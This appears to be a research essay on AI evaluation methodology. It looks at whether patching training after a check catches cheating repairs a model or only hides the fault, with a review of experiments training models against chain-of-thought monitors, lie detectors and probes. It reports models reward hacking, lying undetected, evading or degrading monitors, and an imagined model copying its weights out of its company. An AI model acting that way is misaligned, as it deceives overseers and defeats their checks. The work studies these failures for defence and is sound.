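Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words. A short description can hold little information about the quirks of a test set. They ran the test with AI agents because an agent, unlike a human researcher, can start again with no memory of what it has seen.

Each experiment had three roles, all played by copies of Claude Opus. An explorer tried to improve a model over up to several hundred rounds, and saw the model's score on a validation set after each one. A compressor then read the explorer's records and described the method in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A reproducer received only this description and the training data, and trained a model from scratch. A third dataset, which no agent saw, measured true performance.

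The eight datasets covered census records, synthetic gene-expression data, the sentiment of sentences, two image-classification tasks, image generation, language modelling and the training of a reward model. In all eight, the explorers' validation scores stayed close to their scores on the unseen data. The explorers set 41 new best scores, and with 32-token descriptions the reproducers came within 5% of 38 of them or did better. The three failures were on the two image-classification tasks. A description of this length can simply name a standard model and a few training settings. On the language-modelling task, performance held with 16-token descriptions but collapsed with 8-token ones.

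The descriptions did carry information. In a control on six of the datasets, reproducers given an empty description performed about as well as the explorer had in its first round and never matched its later results.

In a second experiment, the explorers learned only whether each new model beat the best so far. They did as well as or slightly better than explorers that saw full scores on all eight datasets. On the five classification tasks, where the bound applies, the tighter version of the bound gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points. The actual differences between scores on validation and unseen data were 0.0 to 1.9 points and fell within the margins on every task.

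In the third experiment, Bertran and colleagues deliberately tried to cause overfitting. They told the explorers to maximise validation accuracy above all else and let them read the validation examples. For several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 new best scores, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. Reproducers working from 128-token descriptions couldn't match these inflated scores. A rule that flagged any score the reproducer fell more than 5% short of caught all 38, and also flagged 6 of the other 64.

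The explorers in this last condition overfitted by training directly on the validation data, which is much cruder than anything that happens when researchers read results and write patches. The experiment shows that the compression test can detect gross overfitting, but not how well it would detect the subtle kind. The guarantee also assumes that the agents learned about the validation data only through the messages. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold, because Claude may have seen parts of these public datasets during training.

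Sun and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, propose up to eight changes per round to a classifier for 200 rounds, and reused one test set throughout. When that set had 2,000 cases, 20.7% of the changes that one common method accepted brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples. Yet the reused set overstated the method's total gain by only about half a point, out of nearly seven. If patches behaved like this, the check's overall score would be roughly right even though about one accepted patch in five didn't help.

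The paper's own method returned only the decision to accept or reject, and required stronger evidence as the number of possible histories grew. It accepted no false improvements and reached almost the same final accuracy as the best of the other methods. But a simpler correction, which allows for the number of tests and ignores adaptive dependence, also accepted no false improvements, though it rejected many real ones. So most of the false improvements that other methods accepted may have come from testing many candidates, and the experiment doesn't show how much adaptive dependence contributed.

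### Overfitting to a sample and to a blind spot

The theory and most of these experiments concern a sample of cases. Kaggle compares a prediction with a known answer, so a new sample of cases exposes any error. A check for exploits can also misjudge an individual case, and new cases of the same kind don't expose that error.

Let s be the share of episodes the check flags in its sample, f the share it would flag over all the cases it could draw, and c the share in which the model really cheats. If the check never flags honest work, then

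c − s = (f − s) + (c − f)

The first bracket is the sampling error, which the bound limits and which shrinks as the number of cases grows. The second bracket is the share of episodes in which the model uses an exploit from the check's blind spot, and it doesn't depend on n or M. In the earlier example with 100 exploits, the 0% reading after patching matched f exactly, even when the model was still cheating in half of its episodes.

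The researchers in the coding example avoided overfitting to a sample by running their second check on 1,000 new problems. They couldn't use what they had learned from the first 1,000 to predict which problems would come next, so M went back to 1 and the margin to about 4 points. But programs like the one from Claude Code that printed 0 for every large input could pass on the new problems too. Adding a million more problems from the same source would give a very precise pass rate, but that rate could still count incorrect programs as correct.

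Gallego's experiments show how large the second kind of error can be. Three language models improved programs for graphics processors, and each program was scored on a fixed set of configurations. Of the 53 programs that ran faster on those configurations, 16 either failed or showed no worthwhile speed-up on a configuration that the search had never used. In two of those 16 cases, the hardware left no room for improvement. More measurements on the original configurations would have confirmed the gains each time, and the problem appeared only with a different kind of test case.

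The finding that good methods fit into short descriptions is less reassuring here. A patch as short as "move the test file out of reach" can't carry much information about which 1,000 problems the check happened to draw, so it is unlikely to overfit to them. But it is enough to close one exploit that the check can detect. Even listing all 80 of the 100 exploits that the check can detect takes only about 69 bits, roughly a fifth of what it takes to name the 60 failed programs. A second team could apply the same patches from the description alone and get the same clean result, so the compression test would not flag a problem.

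The bound also treats all bits alike, however researchers use them. From a transcript, researchers learn which problem the model cheated on, which could help them overfit to the sample, and how it cheated, which they need to know for a real repair.

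## Whether selecting models by a check differs from training on it

When a check catches a cheating model, the developer can discard the model and try a different training method, or patch the method by changing only the part that seems to have caused the cheating. Discarding uses only the check's pass or fail result, while patching also uses what the check found to shape the next model. In March 2025, MacDermott argued that using a detector to accept or reject models is much safer than training on it. This argument is strongest for discarding, and how far it applies to patching depends on what a patch does to a model that has already failed.

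### Discarding failures and penalising them

MacDermott imagines a developer with a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, one that does what its developers intend. Only 10% of the ideas work. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. But the test is easy to get around, because for every misaligned model that fails it, there is another with almost the same weights that is just as misaligned and passes.

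Suppose the developer lowers the reward whenever the model fails the test. Training then favours any change that avoids the penalty, and for a misaligned model the easiest is probably a small change that lets it pass while staying misaligned. Almost every model ends up passing, whether or not it is aligned, so the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%. MacDermott presents this as likely, not proven, because nobody can be sure how the penalty would change training.

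Suppose the developer leaves the test out of training, runs it once at the end, discards any model that fails and draws another idea at random. Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass. Of the 90 misaligned models, 9 also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, and this figure does follow strictly from the assumptions. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* attributes the difference between selecting by the test and training on it to optimisation pressure: discarding a model does not push it towards a similar model that passes. Because only 18 models in 100 pass, the developer has to train between five and six on average to get one that does.

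MacDermott illustrates the point with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops passers-by and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first person who can do it speaks French. Bob puts the sentence and the prize on a poster, so a passer-by who speaks no French uses a chatbot to translate it and collects the money.

Patching differs from both selecting and training. Suppose Carol finds that a pupil can't translate a sentence, pays for French lessons, and then asks the pupil to translate it again. The pupil may learn French if the teacher knows only that the pupil needs it, but may learn little beyond that sentence if the teacher has seen it.

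### Weak tests and ideas that fail together

The 50% figure depends on the test being good and a fair share of the ideas working. MacDermott also gives a much less favorable case, in which 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. Passing then raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to about 2%.

Several weak tests could together be as informative as one strong test if they failed independently. Seven tests like this one would multiply the odds by 2⁷, or 128, and raise the chance that a model passing all of them is aligned to 56%. But if an aligned model passes each test 80% of the time and a misaligned one 40% of the time, only about one run in 270 would pass all seven. Few developers could afford that many runs, and tests built by the same people for the same purpose are unlikely to be independent.

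The ideas may not be independent either. MacDermott's calculation gives each idea a separate 10% chance of working, but the same research community, often the same few people, produces most of the ideas and applies them to similar models trained on similar data. Many ideas may work if alignment is easy, and perhaps none will if it is hard.

In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is 10%, and if the first two fail and the third passes, it is about 1%. A developer who keeps drawing models until one passes will eventually get a pass whether alignment is easy or hard. Averaged over both possibilities, the accepted model has a 10% chance of being aligned, no better than with the penalty.

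In a milder case, where it is equally likely that 20% of the ideas work or that none do, a developer who keeps drawing ends up with an aligned model about 35% of the time. Discarding therefore helps most when some ideas work and others don't, and the developer has to keep count of the failures. A reply to MacDermott also argues that each failure on a good test should lower the developer's confidence in the remaining ideas.

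### Searching by score

Real researchers don't draw ideas blindly, as MacDermott acknowledges, and they usually want the highest score they can get, not just a pass.

Picking the model with the highest score can undo the benefit of discarding models that fail the test, even if no model trains on it. Suppose there are 1,000 models in MacDermott's proportions, so 90 aligned and 90 misaligned ones pass. Three of the misaligned ones get a perfect score because of a flaw in the test, while no aligned model scores above 95%. Picking a passing model at random would give a 50% chance of an aligned one, but picking the top scorer would always give a misaligned one.

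The search is still far coarser than gradient descent, which can adjust billions of a model's weights thousands of times, each time in the direction that reduces the penalty. A research team might manage a few dozen runs and change a handful of things between them. In principle, a team could tune an image classifier's settings until it had memorised the validation set, but this would take an impractical number of runs. MacDermott relies on this not happening in practice, and the Kaggle competitions that Roelofs and colleagues studied support that claim. The evidence is less reassuring for a check with a blind spot, because a few decisions may be enough to steer the search towards exploits the check can't detect.

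### Whether a reserved test has any special status

The reply to MacDermott questions the idea that developers should always keep a good test out of training. Ordinary training already includes many partial measures of alignment, such as people's or models' judgements about which answers are good. Nobody chose that mixture to protect a particular test, so there is no obvious reason to treat it as the natural starting point. The relevant measure is the final odds that a model that passes the test is aligned.

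In MacDermott's example, if the test is left out of training, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test. Passing has a likelihood ratio of 9, so the odds become even for a model that passes. If training on the test made passing useless as evidence of alignment, the ratio would fall to 1. Training on it would still be the better choice if it raised the share of aligned models above 50%. If the ratio fell only to 3, a share above 25% would be enough.

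The reply suggests that such an improvement could happen early in training. A weak model may be unable to fake a good result, so pressure to pass might shape its values, and those values might last as it becomes more capable. The same pressure applied late might teach a capable model only how to pass. The reply offers this as a conjecture about how values form in models.

It also disputes how much follows from passing and failing models being close together, because the rest of the reward matters too. If the rest of the reward is ten units higher for the failing version of a misaligned model, a one-unit penalty for failing won't change much. If it is equal for both versions, the same penalty could decide the matter. MacDermott's 10% is therefore plausible under particular conditions, some of which have been tested in experiments that train models against monitors.

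A badly chosen test can do harm once it is part of training. The reply gives the example of a test that favours models that confess to few mistakes. A mostly aligned model may fail because it admits its small faults, while a misaligned model that learns to admit nothing passes. Discarding the models that fail would then remove the better ones.

### A patched model is not a fresh draw

MacDermott's calculation holds only if each new model is independent of the last one's failure, and a patched model isn't. It shares most of its data and environments with the model that failed, and often an earlier checkpoint. The researchers have also changed it in response to what the check found. The final odds therefore depend on how patching changes the models that fail.

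Go back to the 100 models, of which 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass while 81 misaligned ones fail. Suppose the developer patches all 81. Let q be the share that the patch repairs, so that they become aligned and pass. Let r be the share that it hides, so that they stay misaligned but now pass. (In the earlier example with 100 exploits, r was a share of cheating, and here it is a share of models.) The remaining models still fail. Then

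aligned share of passing models = (9 + 81q) / (18 + 81q + 81r)

| Share repaired, q | Share hidden, r | Models that pass, out of 100 | Aligned share of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 67 | 74% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 67 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 67 | 26% |
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 9% |

With q at 0.5 and r at 0.1, the calculation gives 49.5 / 66.6, or about 74%. With the two values swapped, it gives 17.1 / 66.6, or about 26%. The check passes about 67 models out of 100 in both cases, so a developer who sees only its results can't tell which case applies. The last row, where the patch hides every failing model, roughly matches what MacDermott expects from a penalty.

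These values are invented, and the formula is only an illustration. It assumes that a patch never harms an aligned model, and it leaves out the one aligned model that fails the test. If that model also passed after patching, the percentages in the middle rows would rise by at most about one percentage point.

A developer usually has one model, which failed the check, was patched and now passes. Models that passed without a patch no longer matter, so the chance that this model is aligned is q / (q + r), or 83% for the helpful patch and 17% for the harmful one. A fresh model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, so under MacDermott's assumptions patching is better than starting again exactly when it repairs more models than it hides.

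This threshold depends on how often the ideas work. If half of them worked, a fresh model that passed would be aligned 90% of the time, and a patch would do better only if it repaired more than nine models for each one it hid. In the bleak case, where a pass raises the chance of alignment from 1% to 2%, a patch that repaired one model for every 49 it hid would still slightly beat a fresh draw, though the developer would almost certainly end up with a misaligned model using either method.

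Later patches may also do less good than earlier ones, if the simplest faults are patched first. Suppose the first patch has q at 0.5 and r at 0.1, which leaves about 32 models still failing. The developer patches those again, but their faults are harder to understand, so this time q is 0.2 and r is 0.4. About 19 more models now pass, but only a third of them are aligned. The aligned share of all passing models falls from 74% to 65%, even though more models pass the check. This would justify the concern in *Putting up Bumpers* about models that pass only after many attempts.

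### What makes repair likelier than hiding

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* says that the next attempt's chance of success depends on how far back the developers roll the training and how much the evaluation taught them about what went wrong. Starting over with a substantially different method is close to making an independent attempt. Continuing from the model that failed means making a small change to a misaligned model. If the most similar model that passes the evaluation is also misaligned, as MacDermott supposes, a small change is the kind most likely to hide the problem.

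A long rollback gives no protection if the developers then repeat the same training with one exploit closed. They need to have learned something more general about the cause. The essay suggests having a language model describe the misbehaviour at several levels of generality, then extracting a principle from the description and training the model on that principle. It also lists a method in which the model finishes a task, sees the grader's result, and reflects on how it could have served the user better and what tricks might have fooled the grader. A copy of the model that can see this reflection then teaches the original.

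According to the essay, methods like these are likely to produce less hidden misbehaviour than a plain penalty. Kutasov and colleagues provide some support for the approach based on principles, as their advice conversations improved behaviour well beyond the check.

Another reason to expect repair is the hypothesis that training changes a model's propensities (what it tends to do) faster than its capabilities (what it can do). A model that can already solve a task honestly needs only a change in propensity to stop cheating on it, while hiding the cheating well might require a new capability, such as predicting what a reviewer will notice. If the hypothesis is right, brief retraining would tend to repair a model before it could learn to hide its cheating.

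The hypothesis is more convincing for disguise than for rerouting. A model that reroutes to an exploit it already uses occasionally, as the models in Lyu and colleagues' experiments did, needs no new capability. If the model can't solve the task, honest work is harder to learn than switching to that exploit.

The hypothesis also offers little reassurance about models that are already capable. The reply to MacDermott predicts that getting round some tests will become trivial late in training, perhaps without any visible reasoning. For such a model, hiding, like repair, would need only a change in propensity, so repair would no longer have an early advantage.

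### Degrees of pressure on the check

A developer has more choices than training on a detector or leaving it alone. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, recommends monitoring models during training by reading their internal computations. A more capable model may get better at acting aligned in a test, but it won't necessarily get better at not thinking about the fact that it is acting. In the discussion below the essay, a commenter ranks what developers might do when a detector of this kind fires:

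1. They can add the rate at which it fires to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce.
2. They can hill-climb on it, which means comparing training methods by how often the detector fires and keeping the best, without using it in training.
3. They can try to understand the mechanism that went wrong and change the training to fix it.
4. They can stop altogether, call for a global moratorium and try a new approach to AI years later.

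The commenter thinks all four put some pressure on models to hide their misbehaviour, each less than the one before. Even stopping has this effect if developers keep changing approach until they find one that doesn't trigger the detector. The result depends on whether the pressure towards alignment outpaces the pressure towards hiding. The commenter expects q to rise relative to r as developers move down the list.

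The patching loop usually combines hill-climbing with diagnosis, and it is debatable which of the two wears out the check faster. Adaptive data analysis implies that diagnosis should, because it reveals more information than a score does. Diagnosis is considered gentler only because researchers can use that information to remove the cause of a problem, which a score alone doesn't let them do. If they misread the transcripts and treat a symptom, they have still drawn more information from the check, but the cause remains.

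The commenter would have developers train on almost no detectors, unless they had a great many that weren't closely correlated. Developers would hill-climb on some and reserve the best for raising the alarm if alignment was failing. The commenter also sees no point in building a detector if nobody will act on its results.

Developers may find it hard to act on the failures a check reveals. Hubinger considers it quite plausible that they could reliably identify misaligned models but have no good way to fix them except training against the signal that revealed the problem. Then q would be close to zero for every available patch. Almost any patched model that passed would still be misaligned, with the patch hiding the problem from the check, and starting again would produce repeated failures. Another comment in the discussion makes a similar point about evaluations for containing untrusted models: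 unless developers can at least sometimes train an aligned model, the evaluation will keep finding misalignment indefinitely.

Stopping is also less final than it looks on the list. In an imagined case from the same discussion, a company catches its model trying to copy its own weights outside the company. After several months of panic, the company retrains the model as best it can, brings in external auditors who missed the problem the first time, adds some restrictions and puts the model back into use. By then, developers have used a check they intended purely as an alarm to guide a patch, and the cycle may begin again.

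### Telling progress from a lost signal

In a comment quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the researcher Bronson Schoen argues that if developers train directly against a model's internal computations and stop seeing bad ones, the obvious possibility is that the model now hides them from the check. Schoen therefore wants developers to keep a detector they can be confident the training hasn't compromised. Schoen also predicts that laboratories will adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it causes hiding, and calls this a "completely unreasonable and inverted burden of proof".

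Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replies in the same exchange that losing one signal doesn't mean losing all of them. If simple probes stop working, more complex ones may still work, and a model that has learned to hide one concept may not hide others. He thinks critics would have to show not only that hiding happens, but also that the technique fails at its purpose or that the signal it destroys was useful. Both sides were discussing methods that train on a detector, which patching may not do. Their disagreement about the burden of proof still applies to patching, because the developer has to assume some value for r when nobody has measured it.

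The objection matters less if developers can find out the truth in some other way. In the discussion of Hubinger's essay, Adrià Garriga-Alonso compares alignment to bridge building, where engineers learn from a collapse and build the next bridge better. This works because everyone can see a collapse, whatever the engineers' instruments showed beforehand. Hubinger agrees that fixing problems one after another works well where a person can read a transcript and tell what the model did, and he thinks developers can still do this with current models. The worry is about later systems, whose work may be too complex or whose faults may be too subtle for reviewers to judge.

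In practice, researchers are iterating when they find out why a model failed and then confirm, by some means other than the original check, that the fault has gone, and optimising when they make changes until the check stops flagging the model. One team can do both in the same week with the same check. Confirmation is easy for the prime-counting task, because a programmer can read a sample of the patched model's programs and work out whether they really count primes. When the task is a month of work by a team of agents, confirmation could take more effort than the patch.

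Researchers can also measure repair and hiding in advance by using what Hubinger calls model organisms, which are deliberately built to be misaligned in a known way. Because researchers know the fault, they can patch it using one check and then test directly whether the model still has it. Repeating this over many models would give estimates of q and r for each kind of patch. Hubinger suspects that the strongest evidence for the safety of a future training method will have to come from tests like these. The estimates would apply to a production model only if its faults respond to patches the same way as faults that researchers introduce on purpose.

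## What training directly against monitors has shown, and how far it applies to patching

Nobody knows how often the patches people make repair a model and how often they only hide the fault. Researchers have measured something similar in the inner loop by training models with a monitor's verdict in the reward, then comparing what the monitor flags with what the models did. Some of these models became honest, while others kept cheating and the monitor stopped flagging it. These experiments are the main evidence behind the worry about patching, although patching differs in several ways from penalizing what a monitor flags.

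### Penalties on the chain of thought

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI confirmed this worry experimentally in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, they trained a language model on coding tasks, using the verdict of a monitor that read the model's chain of thought for signs of reward hacking. The model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer made this obvious.

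Baker and colleagues could see this because they knew which programs really cheated and used that knowledge only for evaluation. Cundy and Gleave (2025) make this point in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* when they compare that study with their own. Without that knowledge, the falling number of flags would have looked like success.

The experiment's design may have made it unusually easy to hide cheating. The monitor saw the model's reasoning but not its code edits or other actions, because the researchers wanted to study pressure on the reasoning alone. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports a comment by Josh Levy, who argues that if the monitor had seen the actions too, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than hiding the cheating in both places.

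### When training against a detector produces honesty

Cundy and Gleave, of the research organisation FAR.AI, studied when using a lie detector in training makes a model honest. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. They trained a lie-detecting probe on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. A lie the probe missed scored 2, the truth scored 1, and a lie it caught scored −1. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, on the resulting preferences.

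How often the model lied depended heavily on the share of lies the detector caught. In reinforcement learning, the model lied in 8% of its answers when trained against a detector that caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when the detector caught 57%. The lying rate dropped sharply at a catch rate of roughly 70–75%.

A short calculation shows that the lying models had learned which lies would pass. If the detector catches a share t of lies and the model can't tell which, a lie earns on average

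2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

and the truth earns 1, so lying pays only if t is below one third. At 57%, a lie chosen blindly would earn about 0.3, and the model would have done better to tell the truth. It could profit from lying in 93% of its answers only because the detector missed nearly all of the lies it had learned to tell.

How much the model lied also depended on two other conditions. The first was the strength of KL regularisation, which penalises the model during training for moving away from its starting point, here a fairly honest model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying down towards zero, while a weak one left a model whose answers were about 90% undetected lies. The second was whether training scored the model's own attempts, which lets it explore. When Cundy and Gleave instead used a method that learns only from a fixed set of answer pairs,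 the models lied less than 25% of the time with detectors of realistic quality.

They recommend using a detector that catches over 90% of lies, strongly constraining the trained model to stay close to a trusted model, and keeping another monitor out of the labelling. They doubt that this approach will scale easily, because developers of reasoning models are weakening the constraint to stay close to the starting model, and a more capable model may learn from fewer examples of missed lies.

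*The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), also from FAR.AI, tested similar conditions on coding tasks where models learn to hard-code test answers without being prompted to. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the researchers trained models against deception probes built for other kinds of tasks. Some models learned to evade the probes, but training with a large enough penalty and a strong enough constraint keeping the model close to the original produced honest models.

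The same settings can also give very different results from one run to the next. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, took one configuration from that study, with a weak tie to the original model, and changed only the random seed. Two of their monitors penalised the model for settling early on its final answer. Each of the six runs with these monitors ended with a median suspicion score of zero, but three of the models cheated in 9–16% of their answers and the other three in 88–94%. Without any monitor, the figure was 98%. Training stopped after 120 updates, so the three models that cheated less might have cheated more if it had continued.

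Their third monitor, a probe, also read almost zero in every run, while the models cheated in 95–97% of answers. This was because of a mistake in the set-up. The training code read the probe at a different point in the transcript from where the researchers had validated it, so the probe could detect almost nothing from the first recorded update onward.

A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts which of these outcomes will follow. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used the same model and coding exploit as in their earlier work, *Steering RL Training*, but repeated each experiment with ten seeds. When they penalised answers flagged by a probe or a language-model judge, most runs still ended in reward hacking. They then built artificial monitors by randomly reversing some of the true labels.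 Those that were right 70% or 90% of the time did as well as or better than real monitors of the same or higher accuracy. Unlike random errors, a real monitor's errors follow a pattern, so a model can learn its blind spot.

Wong and colleagues' results are also less encouraging than those of the earlier work, where a penalty based on a probe prevented cheating in all three runs. The earlier probe was trained on examples of the exploit, while the probe that usually failed in Wong and colleagues' work was trained on other kinds of data. When they trained a new probe on examples of the exploit, it again suppressed the cheating. In fresh runs its readings still drifted downwards, which the researchers take as a sign that the models were learning to evade the probe even though they weren't cheating.

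Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) offer a way to predict when a reward will spoil a monitor. They split the reward into a part that depends on the model's final output and a part that depends on its chain of thought. The two parts can be aligned, orthogonal or in conflict. In the prime-counting task, if only a real solution can pass the tests, a reward for reasoning about which numbers are prime is aligned with the reward for passing. A reward for writing the reasoning in clear English is roughly orthogonal, since it favours neither honest work nor cheating. If a table of answers passes the tests and the model loses reward for mentioning tables, the two parts are in conflict, because the model earns the most reward by using a table and not mentioning it.

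They predicted that aligned rewards would make the reasoning easier to monitor, that orthogonal ones would leave it unchanged and that conflicting ones would make it harder. Their abstract reports that training on conflicting rewards did make models harder to monitor, and that these rewards were difficult to optimise. Baker and colleagues' penalty fits the conflicting category, because the model lost reward for reasoning about the loophole in its coding tasks while the loophole stayed open.

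### Evaded checks and degraded checks

If a check flags less cheating than it used to but the model still cheats, the check may have been evaded or degraded, and either can happen without the other. An evaded check gives exploits lower suspicion scores than before, while a degraded check has become worse at telling exploits from honest work.

The usual measure of that power is d′ (pronounced "d prime"), the distance between the average score of exploits and the average score of honest work, counted in standard deviations:

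d′ = (average score of exploits − average score of honest work) / standard deviation

If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, d′ also gives the chance that a randomly chosen exploit scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of honest work. The chance is 50% when d′ is 0, 76% when it is 1 and 99.8% when it is 4.

The table uses invented scores from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The check flags anything above 60.

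| State of the check | Average score, honest work | Average score, exploits | d′ | Exploits flagged | Honest work flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 80 | 4 | 98% | 2% |
| Evaded only | 20 | 60 | 4 | 50% | under 0.1% |
| Degraded only | 70 | 80 | 1 | 98% | 84% |
| Evaded and degraded | 40 | 45 | 0.5 | 7% | 2% |

The check in the second row has lost no information, because lowering its threshold to 40 makes it flag 98% of exploits and 2% of honest work again. No threshold can restore those rates for the check in the third row, which still catches nearly every exploit but also flags most honest work. A team that gets so many false alarms may start to dismiss the real ones.

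Cundy and Gleave found a case close to the second row. Nearly all the answers from the model that lied 93% of the time scored below the detector's threshold, but many scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies, though with more false alarms.

Patching can make it look as if models are evading a check even if no model has learned anything about it. If researchers patch the exploits that the check scores highest, the remaining exploits have a lower average score, even though the check would score each of them the same as before.

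### What happens to monitors that were held out

A developer who adds a detector to training usually holds out another check for the final evaluation. This works only if training against the detector doesn't also make the held-out check less reliable. Researchers use the term "feedback spillover" for cases where feedback on one measure changes a model's behaviour on another that was never part of the reward.

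In July 2026, researchers tested for spillover by training Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on short programming problems. The model earned a reward of 1 if its program passed a single public test, so it could succeed by hard-coding one answer. The researchers multiplied a monitor's suspicion score, which ran from 0 to 1, by a weight and subtracted the result from the reward. The weight was 1 in most runs, but in some they set it to 0.5 or raised it gradually from 0 because they wanted some of the models to cheat.

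The researchers used six monitors. Four were based on language models, with Haiku 3 and DeepSeek-chat each used in two versions, one that read only the trained model's output and one that also read its reasoning. On example programs collected beforehand, a cheating program scored higher than an honest one about 90% of the time with Haiku 3 and 99% with DeepSeek-chat. The other two monitors were probes, one for deception in general and one for reward hacking on these problems. To score a program, the researchers ran the text through a frozen copy of the original model and applied the probe to that copy's activations. Any change in a probe's score therefore came from what the trained model wrote, not from changes inside it.

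In each run except the controls, one monitor affected the reward, and the researchers recorded the scores the other monitors would have given. The controls had no monitor in the reward. The main comparisons include only runs in which the model cheated more than 10% of the time at some point, so the results describe what happens to monitors when a model learns to cheat, not how often models learn to cheat.

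DeepSeek-chat was very hard to evade. Models learned to cheat under it only when the penalty was light, and the cheats that got a lower score often still scored 0.9 out of 1. Haiku 3 was much easier to evade, and models that evaded one version generally evaded the other. Training against the language-model monitors also slightly lowered the scores that the probes gave to cheating. Training against the probes seemed to lower the language-model monitors' scores less often, and the estimates for this effect were very uncertain.

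Degradation, the loss of a monitor's ability to tell cheating from honest work, followed a different pattern. Most monitors degraded a little even in the control runs, probably because a model's programs change as it learns to cheat. After subtracting that loss, the researchers found that training against a probe still strongly degraded all four language-model monitors, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe. Training against Haiku 3 degraded the probes, but training against DeepSeek-chat seemed to improve most of the other monitors.

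In one run that trained against the version of Haiku 3 that read both reasoning and output, held-out monitors failed in different ways. Both versions of Haiku 3 came to score cheating programs near zero, while the probes gave high scores to all programs, including honest ones. All four of these monitors ended with a d′ of about 0. The version of DeepSeek-chat that read the reasoning still gave cheating programs high scores, but its scores for honest programs rose. Its d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, which means that the chance of a cheating program scoring higher than an honest one fell from 99.6% to 81%.

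Across all the runs, evasion was more strongly correlated between monitors than degradation was. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a held-out check is more likely to need a new threshold than to become useless. The runs also suggest that a model that fooled DeepSeek-chat would fool Haiku 3 at least as thoroughly, but the researchers had to extrapolate from very small drops in DeepSeek-chat's scores.

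These results come from one model in one environment and a few dozen runs. Many of the error bars are wide, and some findings are unexplained. For example, certain monitors degraded more when another monitor was in the reward than when they were in it themselves. The researchers also could not have predicted whether training against a language model would help or harm a probe. The evidence that spillover can happen is much stronger than the evidence for the size of the effect between any two monitors.

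Wong and colleagues also found spillover, with a different model and different monitors. In three training runs against a judge based on the language model Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 34%, 33% and 30%. These estimates are also imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the 30% fall runs from 12% to 48%. All the judges used the same prompt, which may have given them some of the same weaknesses.

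The judge whose accuracy fell by 30%, GLM 5.1, was more capable than the one in the reward, so these results look worse for strong monitors than the Qwen3-8B experiments do. Part of the difference may come from measuring accuracy at a fixed threshold, which falls whether a judge is evaded or degraded. A new threshold might have recovered some of the loss. When Wong and colleagues put different judges into the reward, the more capable ones held up better, although all had scored about the same before training. Models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for models trained against Qwen3 235B.

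### Why patching should put less pressure on a check

A penalty gives the model far more chances to learn about a monitor than a patching loop does. In each of Wong and colleagues' coding runs, the model wrote 256 answers per update for 400 updates, so the monitor could affect the reward of 102,400 answers. A team that patches might retrain a few dozen times, and the model never receives the check's verdict on any of its answers.

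The feedback is coarser in that sense, though it doesn't necessarily contain less information. The verdicts in such a run carry at most 102,400 bits, and a few dozen long transcripts can hold as much. But researchers read the transcripts to learn why the model cheated, while a model in the inner loop gets only the reward.

Patching involves no gradient through the check, meaning that no algorithm calculates how to change the weights to lower the check's score. This offers less protection than it seems to. Wong and colleagues didn't calculate a gradient through their probe either. They only subtracted a penalty from the reward when the probe fired, and models still learned to evade it. Judges that return a single number work the same way. A penalty is dangerous because the model gets a separate reward for each answer, thousands of times over. The outer loop has no such reward unless a patch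 adds one.

OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* gives some evidence of how much pressure a monitor can take before it fails. It reports that graders had accidentally been shown the chains of thought of several released models during training, against the company's own policy. OpenAI found no clear loss in how well it could monitor these models, although it expects that enough pressure of this kind would cause one.

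Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the report, and judges that the evidence removes about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The affected grader scored only 1.5% of the episodes for one of the models, GPT-5.4 Thinking. But the training run is so large that even this small share may exceed the amount of training in almost all published experiments on the subject. The review also points out that some properties of a model's reasoning may change much sooner than others. For instance, a model could stop mentioning a rare misaligned goal without any change in the overall monitoring score. Weak training pressure may therefore still do harm, and the same caution applies to patching over many rounds.

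### Why patching can still wear a check out

A single patch can change training far more than a single update. An update moves the weights slightly towards whatever scored well in one batch, while a researcher who understands what the check found can rebuild hundreds of environments in a week. In the earlier example with 100 exploits, one round of patches closed all 80 that the check could detect. A model trained against a monitor would have had to find the other 20 by trial and error.

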